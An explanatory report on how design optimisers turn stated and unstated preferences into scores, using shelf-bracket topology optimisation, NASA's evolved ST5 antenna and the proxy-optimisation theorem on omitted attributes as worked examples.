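# How stated and inferred preferences decide whether an optimiser produces useful designs

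## How a design optimiser works and where preferences enter

A design optimiser is a computer program that generates candidate designs for an object, scores each one and searches for the design that scores best. Engineers use them to shape brackets and antennas, architects to lay out floor plans, and chemists to propose molecules. The result is useful only as far as the score reflects what people want, and people seldom write all of that down.

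Someone buying a shelf bracket will say she wants it light and strong. She will also be annoyed if a screwdriver cannot reach the screws, if the bracket takes up space on the shelf below, if it costs ten times what the hardware shop charges, or if it looks wrong in the room. Hobbyists who design brackets with optimisation software run into the same problems. Hackaday's *Computer Optimized 3D Printed Bookshelves* (2019) describes one of them, Thomas, whose biggest goal was a bracket that looked cool. His brackets were stronger than the wall, which made them hard to mount, and he resorted to construction adhesive. One reader objected that the design wasted shelf space. Another pointed out that the simulation ignored the direction of printing, which matters because a 3D-printed part is weaker between its layers than along them.

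### The loop

A second hobby project shows the working parts more clearly. In *Topology optimized shelf brackets*, a maker describes a printed bracket for a shelf of coffee cups. The maker estimated that twenty cups and the plywood would weigh 10 kilograms, or about 50 newtons on each bracket, and multiplied that load by eight because printed plastic is hard to predict.

The program first needs a representation, which is a way to describe a bracket in numbers. Topology optimisation computes where to place material inside a given volume, such as the rough outline the maker drew. It typically divides the volume into small cells and gives each cell a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). One complete set of densities is a candidate. The design space contains every design the representation can express, so it excludes any bracket that reaches outside the outline, however good that bracket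 might be.

An evaluator then measures the candidate. It can be a simulator, a trained predictor, a person or an AI model acting as judge. For the coffee-cup bracket it was a finite element analysis, a simulation that computes how far each cell moves under the load. The search uses the resulting score, in this case stiffness, to produce the next candidate. Some searches follow the slope of the score, changing every cell slightly in the direction that improves it. Genetic algorithms instead keep a population of candidates, drop the poor ones, and recombine and mutate the rest. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it, and then somebody selects a result. The maker of the coffee-cup bracket repeated the process several times with different settings before reaching "a desired shape".

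Write $x$ for a design. The true preference, $U(x)$, is how good $x$ is to the people it is for, all things considered, whether or not they can say why. The proxy objective, $R(x)$, is the score that the optimiser actually works with. A useful design is one with a high $U(x)$. What the program solves, though, is

$$\max_{x \in X} R(x) \quad \text{subject to the constraints,}$$

where $X$ is the design space. $U$ appears nowhere in that line. If two brackets have the same $R$, the search has no ground for preferring either, even if one of them covers its own screw holes. If a change raises $R$ by a hair and ruins $U$, the search makes the change.

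*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) draws the same distinction, between a true utility and a proxy that refers to only some of the attributes people care about. According to *T-DominO* (2022), objectives in generative design stand in for preferences that are often difficult or impossible to define mathematically. $U$ is an idealisation, because the buyer, the person who fits the shelf and the manufacturer may each rank brackets differently. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) calls such preferences "incomplete, implicit, or contested". But without some notion of true utility, nobody could say that a high-scoring bracket was a bad one.

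### Constraints and objectives

A requirement can become a constraint, which divides candidates into acceptable and unacceptable, or an objective, which ranks them. In *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023), a design must satisfy its constraints to be valid, but it may do better or worse on a performance target.

A designer who wants a "light and strong" bracket can reasonably make either quality the objective and the other a constraint, and the choice changes the bracket. HKUST's *Fusion 360 Generative Design Workshop* (2021) has students minimise the mass of a shelf bracket, subject to a safety factor of 4 under a load of 25 pounds. Strength beyond that factor doesn't improve the score, so the search keeps removing plastic until it reaches the limit. The maker of the coffee-cup bracket instead maximised stiffness, with volume capped at 40 per cent. Extra stiffness then always improves the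 score, and leaving any of the 40 per cent unused brings no benefit. Autodesk's *Design criteria* lists both minimum mass and maximum stiffness as goals that users of its commercial software can choose between, with limits on safety factor, mass and displacement.

Some authors add a category between objectives and constraints. *CODS* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4 to derive constraints from a user's requirements. It separates hard constraints, which a design must not violate, from soft ones, which express preferences and can be violated. A soft constraint behaves like part of the objective, because violating it makes a design's score worse but a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for the loss.

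A mistake in an objective is easier to notice than one in a hard constraint, because a poor objective tends to produce an odd bracket on the screen, while a constraint that is too tight removes good brackets before anyone sees them. *V-Dream* (2020) gives this danger as a reason for letting designers revise goals and constraints over several rounds.

### Topology optimisation, the standard case

The textbook version of the bracket problem is to minimise compliance, the inverse of stiffness, with a fixed amount of material. Sigmund (2001), in *A 99 line topology optimization code written in Matlab*, states it in a form that students still learn:

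$$\min_{x}\; c(x)=\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{K}\,\mathbf{d}=\sum_{e=1}^{N} x_e^{\,p}\,\mathbf{d}_e^{\top}\mathbf{k}_0\,\mathbf{d}_e$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{V(x)}{V_0}=f,\qquad \mathbf{K}\,\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{F},\qquad 0<x_{\min}\le x_e\le 1 .$$

Here $x_e$ is the density of cell $e$, and $N$ is the number of cells. $\mathbf{F}$ lists the forces on the part, and $\mathbf{d}$ lists the resulting displacements. Engineers usually write $\mathbf{U}$ for displacement, but $\mathbf{d}$ avoids confusion with the symbol for the true preference. The stiffness matrix $\mathbf{K}$ relates forces to displacements, and $\mathbf{K}\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{F}$ when the part is in equilibrium. $\mathbf{k}_0$ is the stiffness matrix of one solid cell, and $\mathbf{d}_e$ lists the displacements of cell $e$'s corners. $V(x)$ is the volume of material, $V_0$ is the volume of the whole outline, and $f$ is the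 fraction of the outline that the material must fill. The small lower limit on density, $x_{\min}$, keeps the equations solvable.

Since $\mathbf{K}\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{F}$, compliance equals $\mathbf{F}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$. For a single load, this is the force multiplied by the distance it moves the bracket, so halving the compliance halves the sag. The exponent $p$, typically 3, discourages intermediate densities. With $p=3$, a cell of density 0.5 uses half the material of a solid cell but has only an eighth of its stiffness, so the search drives cells towards solid or empty.

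Sigmund's program begins with the material spread evenly. It solves for the displacements and then computes, for every cell, how compliance would respond to slightly more material there:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_e}=-p\,x_e^{\,p-1}\,\mathbf{d}_e^{\top}\mathbf{k}_0\,\mathbf{d}_e .$$

This quantity is never positive, so adding plastic never makes the bracket more flexible. Without the volume limit, the best answer would be a solid block. The program averages these values over neighbouring cells so that the result does not depend on how fine the grid is. It then shifts material from cells where it adds little stiffness to cells where it adds more, up to a maximum change per step, and holds the total at $f$. It stops when the densities change by less than 1 per cent, a criterion Sigmund himself calls "sloppy" in a footnote.

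One of the paper's examples is more or less a shelf bracket seen from the side. It is a rectangle of 32 by 20 cells, fixed along its left edge, with a downward force at the lower right corner and material filling 40 per cent of the area. Later papers have kept much the same formulation. Andreassen, Clausen and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient topology optimization in MATLAB using 88 lines of code*, made the program about a hundred times faster on a benchmark and changed the problem only slightly, and *Assessing Finite Element Choice in Structural Topology Optimization* (2026) sets out essentially the same equations.

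The formula represents the buyer's wishes only through stiffness under one stated load and the amount of material, which stands in for weight and loosely for cost. It covers strength only indirectly, through stiffness. Compliance measures how far the bracket gives, and a stiff bracket can still crack at a sharp corner, where stress concentrates. The maker of the coffee-cup bracket rounded the corners of the preserved region before running the optimiser and checked a stress map afterwards. Some other wishes are easy to add. Sigmund shows how to include a second load by summing two compliances, and how to keep chosen cells empty for a pipe. The same method could leave room for a screwdriver. The formula has no term for price or for how the bracket looks in the room.

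### Generative design

Topology optimisation in this form returns one answer. Generative design usually means a broader process in which software produces many candidate designs from a designer's goals and constraints, and the designer compares them, picks from them and often changes the goals. Definitions vary. *Generative Design by Reinforcement Learning* (2020) quotes Krish's narrow one, "a designer driven, parametrically constrained design exploration process", and a loose one from Singh and Gu that includes any digital model used for exploring designs. *Deep Generative Design* (2019) explains how generative design and topology optimisation can be combined. The designer supplies varied boundary conditions, such as where the part is held, and the software runs a topology optimisation for each.

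The idea of evolving useful objects from scratch dates from the 1990s. In *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid*, Bentley (2023) recalls that when he proposed it for a doctorate in 1993, a professor told him nobody could define the function of a table without describing the table. Bentley answered with measurements that assume no shape: a table must hold objects above the ground, be light enough to move and not fall over. A table was the first design his genetic algorithm successfully evolved, and an evolved coffee table was still in use in his living room thirty years later. Evolutionary search later produced an antenna that flew on a NASA spacecraft.

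Commercial tools followed in the 2010s. Wypych's class handout for Autodesk users dates the first use of Galapagos, an optimiser for architects' modelling software, to 2010, and the test release of Autodesk's Refinery to November 2018. *Deep Generative Design* objects that topology optimisation considers only engineering performance, when customers also care about looks.

Generative models, which came next, are neural networks that learn from existing examples and produce new ones. Picard (2024) contrasts them with optimisers, which find exact solutions to precisely defined problems. A generative model samples from what it has learned and may break a hard constraint such as a manufacturing rule. Picard calls a method that combines generative models with optimisers "generative optimization".

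### Where a preference can enter

The design space is the earliest place preferences can enter, and it is easy to overlook. The coffee-cup bracket has a flat side because its maker restricted the software to shapes that would print with almost no supports. Taste can enter the same way. Bentley describes Mutator, a program by the artist William Latham that let anyone breed images by choosing the parents of each generation. The images looked like Latham's no matter who chose, because he had built his own forms into the representation.

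Preferences formally enter a design optimiser through its constraints and its score. In the HKUST workshop, students model the space that installation tools need as a region the bracket must avoid, which fully covers the need for screwdriver access. A preference with no agreed measurement is harder to express in either form. Stewart and colleagues observe that aesthetic qualities often emerge from many design decisions together, so no single setting controls them.

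The evaluator also has preferences built into it, or at least assumptions about what matters. The simulation of the coffee-cup bracket treated it as solid plastic, but the printer filled only 15 per cent of the interior. A search cannot favour brackets that print well if its evaluator gives them the same scores as brackets that print badly. When the evaluator is a person, unstated tastes can affect every step.

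A stopping rule like Sigmund's reflects little of the designer's preferences beyond how long they are willing to wait, but a designer who stops because the shape looks right is applying $U$ directly. Designers also interrupt a run to change its course. When Bentley evolved a car body, the first rear spoiler looked like two large rabbit ears, so he froze everything else and had the program try again. He felt at the time that he had cheated, but now thinks that this is how designers want to work.

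Preferences enter for the last time when someone chooses among the finished designs. In 2018 General Motors redesigned a seat bracket with Autodesk's software. Robotics and Automation News (2018) reports that the engineers set parameters such as connection points, strength and mass, and that the software returned more than 150 valid options. According to the vendor's own account, Autodesk's *General Motors*, the design GM chose replaced eight welded pieces with one and was 40 per cent lighter and 20 per cent stronger. The engineers could still apply other preferences when choosing among the options, but they could only choose from what the search had produced, so any fault shared by every option would also be in the chosen design.

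### Stated and unstated preferences

An explicit preference specification is the set of goals, weights and constraints that people write down before the search, such as the 25 pounds, the safety factor and the 40 per cent. An implicit preference is one that nobody stated but that shows in choices, habits, existing designs or reactions. The wish to keep shelf space free was implicit until the Hackaday reader saw a bracket that ignored it. Saying a preference aloud does not add it to the specification. Thomas told everyone he wanted his bracket to look cool, but the software was still optimising strength and material.

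Recovering the unstated part is a matter of inference, and the phrase "implicit reward analysis" suggests itself for it. The phrase has no single settled usage, and "implicit reward" already has a technical meaning in work on language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on human comparisons without first building a separate model of the reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) gives the quantity that researchers commonly call the implicit reward of a model trained like this:

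$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

In this formula $x$ is a request and $y$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before that training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. A response has a high implicit reward if training made it much more likely. Researchers who study recommender systems instead use the term implicit feedback, for signals such as clicks. Microsoft's *Inferring rewards through interaction* warns that these signals are not the true reward, since optimising for clicks promotes clickbait. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, take the widest view and treat many kinds of human behaviour as evidence about the reward a person has in mind.

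This report uses "implicit reward analysis" in a sense close to theirs, to mean working out which reward would explain a person's choices, a specification, a body of existing designs or a model's behaviour. The result is an estimate of $U$, so an optimiser that maximises it is again maximising an $R$.

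## Turning written requirements into a score

For some objects an explicit specification is enough. On 22 March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, each carrying an antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed from written requirements. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011), these antennas were the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The team published its requirements, the formula it made from them and the changes it made when the satellites' orbit changed, so readers can follow nearly every step from the requirements to the finished antenna.

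### The requirements and the formula

Each satellite was about half a metre across and had to communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. NASA limited the antenna's voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), a measure of how much signal reflects where the antenna meets its cable. A VSWR of 1 means no reflection. NASA also set a minimum gain, the strength of the signal in a given direction. The antenna's gain is measured in dBic. At 0 dBic, the signal is as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions, and at −5 dBic it has about a third of that power. The angles below start from the antenna's axis, so 0° points straight out from the satellite and 90° runs along its surface.

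Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list these key requirements:

| Requirement | Limit | Factor in the score |
|---|---|---|
| VSWR, transmitting (8,470 MHz) | under 1.2 | vswr |
| VSWR, receiving (7,209 MHz) | under 1.5 | vswr |
| Gain from 40° to 80°, all the way round | at least 0 dBic | gain, outlier |
| Mass | under 165 g | none |
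| Size | a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide | none |

In evolutionary computing the score is called a fitness function. The team's was

$$F=\text{vswr}\times\text{gain}\times\text{outlier},$$

and the algorithm searched for the antenna with the lowest $F$, so the proxy objective $R$ is $-F$. (This $F$ has nothing to do with the forces in the bracket problem.)

The vswr factor is the product of two adjusted ratios, $v_r'$ for receiving and $v_t'$ for transmitting:

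$$v_r'=\begin{cases}v_r+2(v_r-1.25) & v_r>1.25\\ v_r & 1.1\le v_r\le 1.25\\ 1.1 & v_r<1.1\end{cases}\qquad v_t'=\begin{cases}v_t+2(v_t-1.15) & v_t>1.15\\ v_t & 1.1\le v_t\le 1.15\\ 1.1 & v_t<1.1\end{cases}$$

For the other two factors, a simulator computes the gain $g$ every 5° from 40° to 90° and every 5° around the axis, about 800 directions in all. Then

$$\text{gain}=1+0.1\sum\max(0,\;0.5-g),\qquad \text{outlier}=1+0.1\,n,$$

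where the sum runs over all the directions and $n$ is the number of directions with a gain below 0.01 dBic. The lowest possible score is $1.1\times1.1\times1\times1=1.21$.

### Scoring one antenna

Suppose a simplified candidate antenna has one set of gain values representing both frequencies. Its VSWR is 1.35 when receiving and 1.18 when transmitting, both of which meet the requirements. Its gain is above 0.5 dBic in all but ten directions. It is 0.3 dBic in six of those and −0.5 dBic in the other four.

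$$\text{vswr}=(1.35+2\times0.10)\times(1.18+2\times0.03)=1.55\times1.24=1.922$$

$$\text{gain}=1+0.1\,(6\times0.2+4\times1.0)=1.52,\qquad \text{outlier}=1+0.1\times4=1.4$$

$$F=1.922\times1.52\times1.4\approx4.09$$

Raising the gain in the four worst directions to 0.3 dBic would, alone, lower $F$ to 2.31. Bringing both VSWR values below 1.1 instead would lower it only to 2.57. Fixing four directions out of 800 would therefore improve the score more than removing nearly all the remaining reflection. This priority follows from the multipliers of 0.1 and 2, although nobody stated it explicitly.

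The formula also lets an antenna make up for violating one requirement by doing well on others. An antenna with excellent VSWR whose gain falls to −0.5 dBic in a single direction, say at 60°, violates the gain requirement but scores $1.21\times1.1\times1.1=1.46$. An antenna with the candidate's VSWR values and ample gain everywhere meets every electrical requirement but gets a worse score, 1.92. A good $F$ therefore doesn't guarantee that an antenna meets the requirements. This did little harm for ST5, because an antenna can reach the minimum score of 1.21 only by meeting all the electrical requirements with room to spare, and because the engineers tested the winners before flight.

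### The judgement in the numbers

The requirements don't determine this formula. The team decided, for example, that lowering the VSWR below 1.1 should not improve the score. That is reasonable because about 0.8 per cent of the power reflects at a VSWR of 1.2 and about 0.2 per cent at 1.1, which leaves little to save. The team also made the transmit VSWR penalty rise three times as fast above 1.15 as just below it, even though NASA would accept anything under 1.2.

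The gain target also includes a margin. NASA required 0 dBic, but the formula penalises anything under 0.5 dBic, which is about 12 per cent more power. Lohn and colleagues describe the difference as a margin for simulation errors. With a target of exactly 0, a small error could leave the real antenna below the requirement.

The program handled manufacturing errors differently. It scored every candidate several times, each time with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. Suppose one antenna scores 1.3 as drawn and 2.4 in its worst copy, while another scores 1.5 as drawn and 1.7 at worst. The program ranks the second antenna higher because its worst score is lower. This favours antennas that still work when a technician bends a wire slightly wrong, a preference that was not in the list of requirements. Antennas that evolved under this rule also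 tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

The same team wrote a quite different score for a second algorithm. It left out VSWR, set the gain target at 3 dBic and summed the squares of the shortfalls, which penalised one large dip more than several small ones. In a 2004 competition entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden report that the best antennas from both algorithms performed very similarly. This suggests that more than one formula was adequate for the requirements, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of antennas and the two algorithms also represented their antennas differently.

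The official requirements also differed slightly from what the mission's managers wanted. NASA had issued a further "desired" specification, with gain rising from 0 dBic at 40° to 2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°, because of how the satellites would be oriented towards the Earth. The team did not design its formula to reach those values. A contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, aimed for them with a conventional antenna, a helix of four wires. Lohn and colleagues say that the helix did not strictly meet the written gain requirement and that the managers accepted it anyway. In the competition entry, they count the same antenna as failing requirements that theirs met, which was correct by the written specification. The managers were apparently willing to give up some of the required pattern for more of the desired one, though neither document gave the rate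 at which they would trade one for the other.

### What the design space left out

The formula could rank only the antennas that the software could describe. For the branching algorithm, each candidate was a small program of drawing commands that either moved an imaginary pen forward to lay down a wire or turned it by some angle. The commands built one arm, and the software made three copies, each a quarter-turn from the last. Lohn and colleagues chose this layout based on past experience with wire antennas. The layout made the search smaller and favoured shapes with a good chance of working.

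Such restrictions, like the rule that gave the coffee-cup bracket its flat side, build preferences into the design space. They are stricter than the score because an optimiser will accept a worse result on one term in $F$ if it gains enough elsewhere, but it can't draw a design that the restrictions exclude.

The orbit change exposed one of these restrictions. While the first evolved antenna was being tested for flight, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, and NASA added a requirement of at least −5 dBic from 0° to 40°. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that an antenna with four identical arms has a null, a direction with practically no signal, along its axis. Every antenna in the old design space had this null, so no change to the formula could have fixed the problem. The team therefore replaced the four arms with one.

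They also removed branches from the representation, because they had found branching antennas hard to build to the necessary precision. This was simpler than penalising each branch, which would have required them to agree on the size of the penalty, and it gave the preference absolute priority. The same group handled a weaker preference the same way in a later antenna for a NASA communications satellite. The specification set no maximum height, but the engineers wanted a low antenna, so the representation allowed only heights between three and four wavelengths.

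Other changes did go into the score. The satellites spin at about 40 revolutions a minute, so a gain that varies around the axis would make the signal rise and fall. The team replaced the outlier factor with a smoothness factor, based on the standard deviation of the gain around the axis at each angle. It also gave each angle its own target and weight. From 0° to 80° the target became 2 dBic. The penalty for a shortfall was its size in decibels, with any part below 0 dBic counted three times, multiplied by the weight for that angle. At the higher frequency the weight was 0.4 near the axis, 3 at 60° and 4 at 70°. A gain of −1 dBic therefore added $3\times(2+3)=15$ to the penalty at 60°, but only $0.4\times5=2$ at 20°. NASA required only −5 dBic near the axis, so the target there was again stricter than the requirement, but the low weight kept the penalty for missing it small. Linden and colleagues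 list the weights without deriving them.

*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a short NASA summary, describes the changes as minimal and mostly in the fitness functions. That fairly describes the programming effort, but the other changes would have been useless without the switch to a single arm.

### How well it did

The team designed and prototyped a new antenna within a month of the change. For the original antenna, Lohn and colleagues estimate that design and fabrication took about three person-months, compared with five for the contractor's helix. That estimate probably excludes the time spent developing the software. According to an article in SpaceNews before the launch, NASA scientists had spent two years developing it, and it then took about ten hours to produce the initial design. The time saving seems more certain for the second antenna, because the software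 already existed.

Linden and colleagues also measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite, which has one on top and one underneath. Two helices reached an efficiency of 38 per cent and two evolved antennas 93 per cent. A mixed pair, the closest match to what flew, reached 80 per cent. NASA's *Evolved Antenna* (2004) says that each satellite would have one evolved antenna, and the other was a conventional helix. The contractor had designed its helix for the original orbit and for high gain near 90°, so the gap isn't a pure test of evolution against human skill. The team got efficiency as a by-product of good gain over a wide range of angles, without a term for it in the formula.

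The claim that the first antenna met all its requirements also needs a small qualification, because the prototype's VSWR was slightly above the limits in the test chamber. Lohn and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that proper matching would bring the values within the specification.

### Sums, products and thresholds

Engineers could have combined the same wishes in other ways. The most common is a weighted sum. If $c_1,\dots,c_n$ measure how bad a design is on each criterion, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the optimiser minimises

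$$w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots+w_nc_n,$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The formula is simple, and a designer can explain it to a client in a minute. It also commits her to the view that enough of one quality makes up for any lack of another, at a constant rate. For a shelf bracket, that means each gram saved is worth the same amount of extra sag whether the shelf is almost level or nearly on the floor. The weights are harder to interpret than they look, because their effect depends on how she scaled the criteria. If she rescales sag so that the same bracket gets twice the number, she has doubled its importance without touching a weight.

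A product behaves differently. NIST's *Multiple responses*, a chapter in the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, describes a version that is widespread in industry. Each quality gets a desirability $d_i$ between 0 (unacceptable) and 1 (ideal), and the total is the geometric mean

$$D=(d_1d_2\cdots d_k)^{1/k}.$$

If any quality scores zero, $D$ is zero. The ST5 formula is also a product, but its factors are penalties that start at 1 or slightly above, so a failure multiplies the score but cannot rule out a design. This is why the antenna with one bad direction could beat a compliant one.

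Each term in the score has its own thresholds. For a quality to maximise, the engineer sets a lower limit $L$ and a target $T$. Desirability is 0 below $L$, rises between the two, and stays at 1 above $T$. ST5's rule for VSWR below 1.1 caps the score in the same way. In NIST's worked example, a recipe for tyre tread, the best compromise had a desirability of 1 for one measure of stiffness but only 0.34 for resistance to abrasion. The combined score was 0.596, although all four qualities were within their limits. NIST recommends confirming the result with experiments, particularly because the fitted formula for stiffness was poor.

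### How a weighted sum misses a good compromise

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tests these formulas on invented trade-off curves whose exact shape is known. It is easier to see the point with brackets, so let $c_1$ be a bracket's mass and $c_2$ its sag. One of Frommann's curves is

$$c_2=1-0.5\,c_1-0.5\,c_1^2.$$

The curve runs from the lightest bracket, which sags the most, to the stiffest, which is the heaviest. A balanced bracket between them scores 0.562 on both mass and sag. The weight on mass is $w$ and the weight on sag is $1-w$.

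| | Lightest | Stiffest | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, sag | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.562, 0.562 |
| Weighted sum, $w=0.3$ (low is good) | 0.70 | **0.30** | 0.562 |
| Weighted sum, $w=0.5$ (low is good) | **0.50** | **0.50** | 0.562 |
| Weighted sum, $w=0.7$ (low is good) | **0.30** | 0.70 | 0.562 |
| Larger of the two weighted terms, $w=0.5$ (low is good) | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.281** |
| Desirability, with $d=1-c^2$ (high is good) | 0 | 0 | **0.684** |

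The balanced bracket scores 0.562 whatever the weight. The lightest scores $1-w$ and the stiffest scores $w$, and one of those is always 0.5 or less, so no weight can make the balanced bracket win. A designer who varied the weight to find a compromise would see the result jump from one extreme to the other and might conclude that no compromise existed. When Frommann tried 99 weights on this curve, the weighted sum gave only endpoints.

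The trouble arises because the curve bulges away from the ideal point, where mass and sag would both be 0. Frommann's other curve bends towards the ideal point. Its balanced design scores 0.373 on both criteria, and equal weights select a point close to that design. In a real project, the designer seldom knows in advance which way the curve bends.

Minimising the larger of the two weighted terms solves the problem here because a good value in one criterion can't hide a bad value in the other. Desirability solves it by scoring both extremes zero. But that zero is a choice, as Frommann points out, and depends on the particular curve and on multiplying the scores. His fourth method uses fuzzy logic, which lets the designer state rules about combinations, such as that a bracket is undesirable if either its mass or its sag is undesirable.

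A designer who really would trade mass for sag at a constant rate should choose one of the extreme brackets, not the balanced one, and the weighted sum gives her the correct answer. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (2005) distinguishes how important each quality is from how far a surplus of one may compensate for a shortage of another. Weights express only importance. Choosing a weighted sum also sets the level of compensation, usually without the designer noticing.

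### Leaving the trade-off open

A designer can also postpone the choice by first finding the Pareto front. A design is on the front if no available design improves one criterion without worsening another. All three brackets above are on it. A bracket with a mass of 0.6 and a sag of 0.6 is not, because the balanced bracket is better on both. To find the front, people must agree on which qualities matter and whether more or less of each is better, but not on how much of one to trade for another.

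One way to approximate the front is to optimise a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights. de Weck and Willcox, in lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, point out that evenly spaced weights often produce designs bunched in a few places, and that no weights reach the non-convex parts of the front. Genetic algorithms can approximate the front directly because they keep a population of candidates. A popular one, NSGA-II, ranks candidates by whether others beat them on every criterion, and among candidates of equal rank it selects those in less crowded parts of the front first.

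*ECLIPSE* (Foreback, Weiler and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the ST5 work, uses that approach to evolve antennas for two objectives, sensitivity in a chosen direction and simplicity. The best designs had roughly the sensitivity the researchers would expect from an array of two antennas, which could save money, though this result is based on one run and on simulation. The ST5 team had dealt with awkward shapes by forbidding branches, but making simplicity an objective lets an engineer see how much sensitivity each extra complication adds. ECLIPSE kept other requirements in its design space, where the software rejects antennas with short circuits and spacecraft without enough room for cargo.

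Somebody still has to choose a design from the front. With more than two criteria, the front becomes a surface that is difficult to picture, and comparing its points one by one is even harder.

### Why the specification was enough

Engineers already knew how to measure what NASA wanted from this antenna. It had to send and receive at two frequencies over a stated range of angles, all in units that textbooks define. Its appearance didn't matter, as it would have in a chair or a house. A NASA feature compares it to a ball of unwound paper clips, and Jason Lohn, who led the project, said that no human would build an antenna so crazy. The requirements that $F$ omitted also happened to be easy to meet. According to SpaceNews, the antenna fitted into a space of 2.5 centimetres, so it was never likely to exceed the 15-centimetre cylinder.

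The evaluator was also fast enough to run very often and accurate enough to trust for most of the search. The algorithm examined millions of candidates. Bruce Blevins, who worked at the contractor's laboratory, estimated that an experienced designer would need twelve years to get through 100,000. To reach that speed, the team simulated each antenna on an infinite metal plate instead of the actual satellite. They then checked the promising ones on a plate of the right size and finally in a test chamber. Linden and colleagues expect similar success wherever simulators are fast, accurate and capable enough, a condition that rules out a good deal of engineering. Foreback and colleagues report that a single evaluation in their field routinely takes from seconds to hours, and occasionally days, so repeating a run is usually impractical.

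Experienced people supplied much of what the requirements lacked. They knew that wire antennas were promising, how far to trust the simulator and which shapes a technician would struggle to solder. NASA's feature calls setting up such an algorithm "like an art form". When the mission changed, somebody gave them the new requirements in decibels and degrees before launch.

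## What happens to requirements that are left out

The ST5 team left mass and size out of the antenna's score, which caused no problem because any sensible wire antenna was small and light. An omitted requirement is usually less likely to be met if it conflicts with something in the score. Suppose a bracket's score rewards stiffness, but a screwdriver needs a clear path through the spot where extra plastic would stiffen the bracket most. The search will fill that path because plastic there raises the score.

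Most of what people want from an object takes material, money, space or time, and so does most of what designers put into a score, so omitted qualities often compete with scored ones. Some don't. The colour of the plastic doesn't affect a bracket's stiffness, for example, so a search for stiffer brackets leaves colour to chance. A few omitted qualities even improve by accident, as the efficiency of the ST5 antennas did.

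### A chair made from twelve units

Here is a constructed example. A designer has 12 units of material to divide among the strength, comfort and stability of a chair. Each extra unit spent on a quality helps less than the one before, so let the true preference be

$$U=\sqrt{\text{strength}}+\sqrt{\text{comfort}}+\sqrt{\text{stability}}.$$

She writes a score for strength and comfort and forgets stability, so $R=\sqrt{\text{strength}}+\sqrt{\text{comfort}}$.

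| Strength, comfort, stability | R | U |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 (start) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | **6.00** |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 (end) | **4.90** | 4.90 |

The search first improves the chair by any standard, and at (4, 4, 4) it reaches the best chair possible with 12 units. Four units are still in stability, where they add nothing to $R$, so the search moves them too. A designer who watched only $R$ would see steady progress throughout, with no sign that the chair had passed its best point. If the search had only ignored stability, the chair would have kept its original 8 units of stability.

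Most of the damage comes from losing the last unit of stability. With that unit left, the chair is still slightly better than the original. Losing it lowers the chair's value by 0.79, more than twice the search's peak gain over the original.

A minimum of 2 units for stability would have stopped the search at (5, 5, 2), where $U$ is 98 per cent of the maximum. The minimum doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the designer remembers to set one. A minimum of 1, which is too low, gives a $U$ of 5.69, and a minimum of 6, which is too high, gives (3, 3, 6) and a $U$ of 5.91.

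### The theorem on omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. In their model, a design $s$ has $L$ attributes. $U$ depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only $J<L$. Both functions are continuous, and each increases when any attribute it depends on increases. A design is feasible if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also increases with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute $k$ has a lowest possible value, $b_k$. The optimiser eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go.

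If the search settles on a design $s^*$, then every omitted attribute is at its lowest value:

$$s_k^*=b_k\quad\text{for every omitted }k.$$

Suppose the final chair still had some stability. Removing a little of it would free some material, and using that material to add strength would raise the proxy. So the chair didn't have the highest possible proxy value.

This result shows where the omitted attributes end up, but not how bad the design is. The chair can't get worse than 4.90 this way, because stability can't fall below zero. Other attributes, such as a bracket's price, can always get worse. If the score leaves out price, nothing stops the search from choosing a more expensive alloy for slightly more stiffness.

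A second theorem covers these cases. Pick any level of utility $u$, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy will bring $U$ down to $u$ or below, provided that the lowest possible value of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every $u$ if and only if the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Loosely, a design that changes far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this is true if, roughly, every quality has returns that diminish towards nothing, every quality always costs at least some fixed amount, and both utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute.

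Real design problems often break the theorem's assumptions. Rounding a corner may require no sacrifice elsewhere in the design. A bracket that has to fit inside an outline can take up only a limited part of the shelf below. Many searches stop well short of the maximum, and a narrow design space may contain no terrible designs. The theorem's warning therefore applies more to thorough searches through wide design spaces than to a student optimising four dimensions of a bracket over an afternoon.

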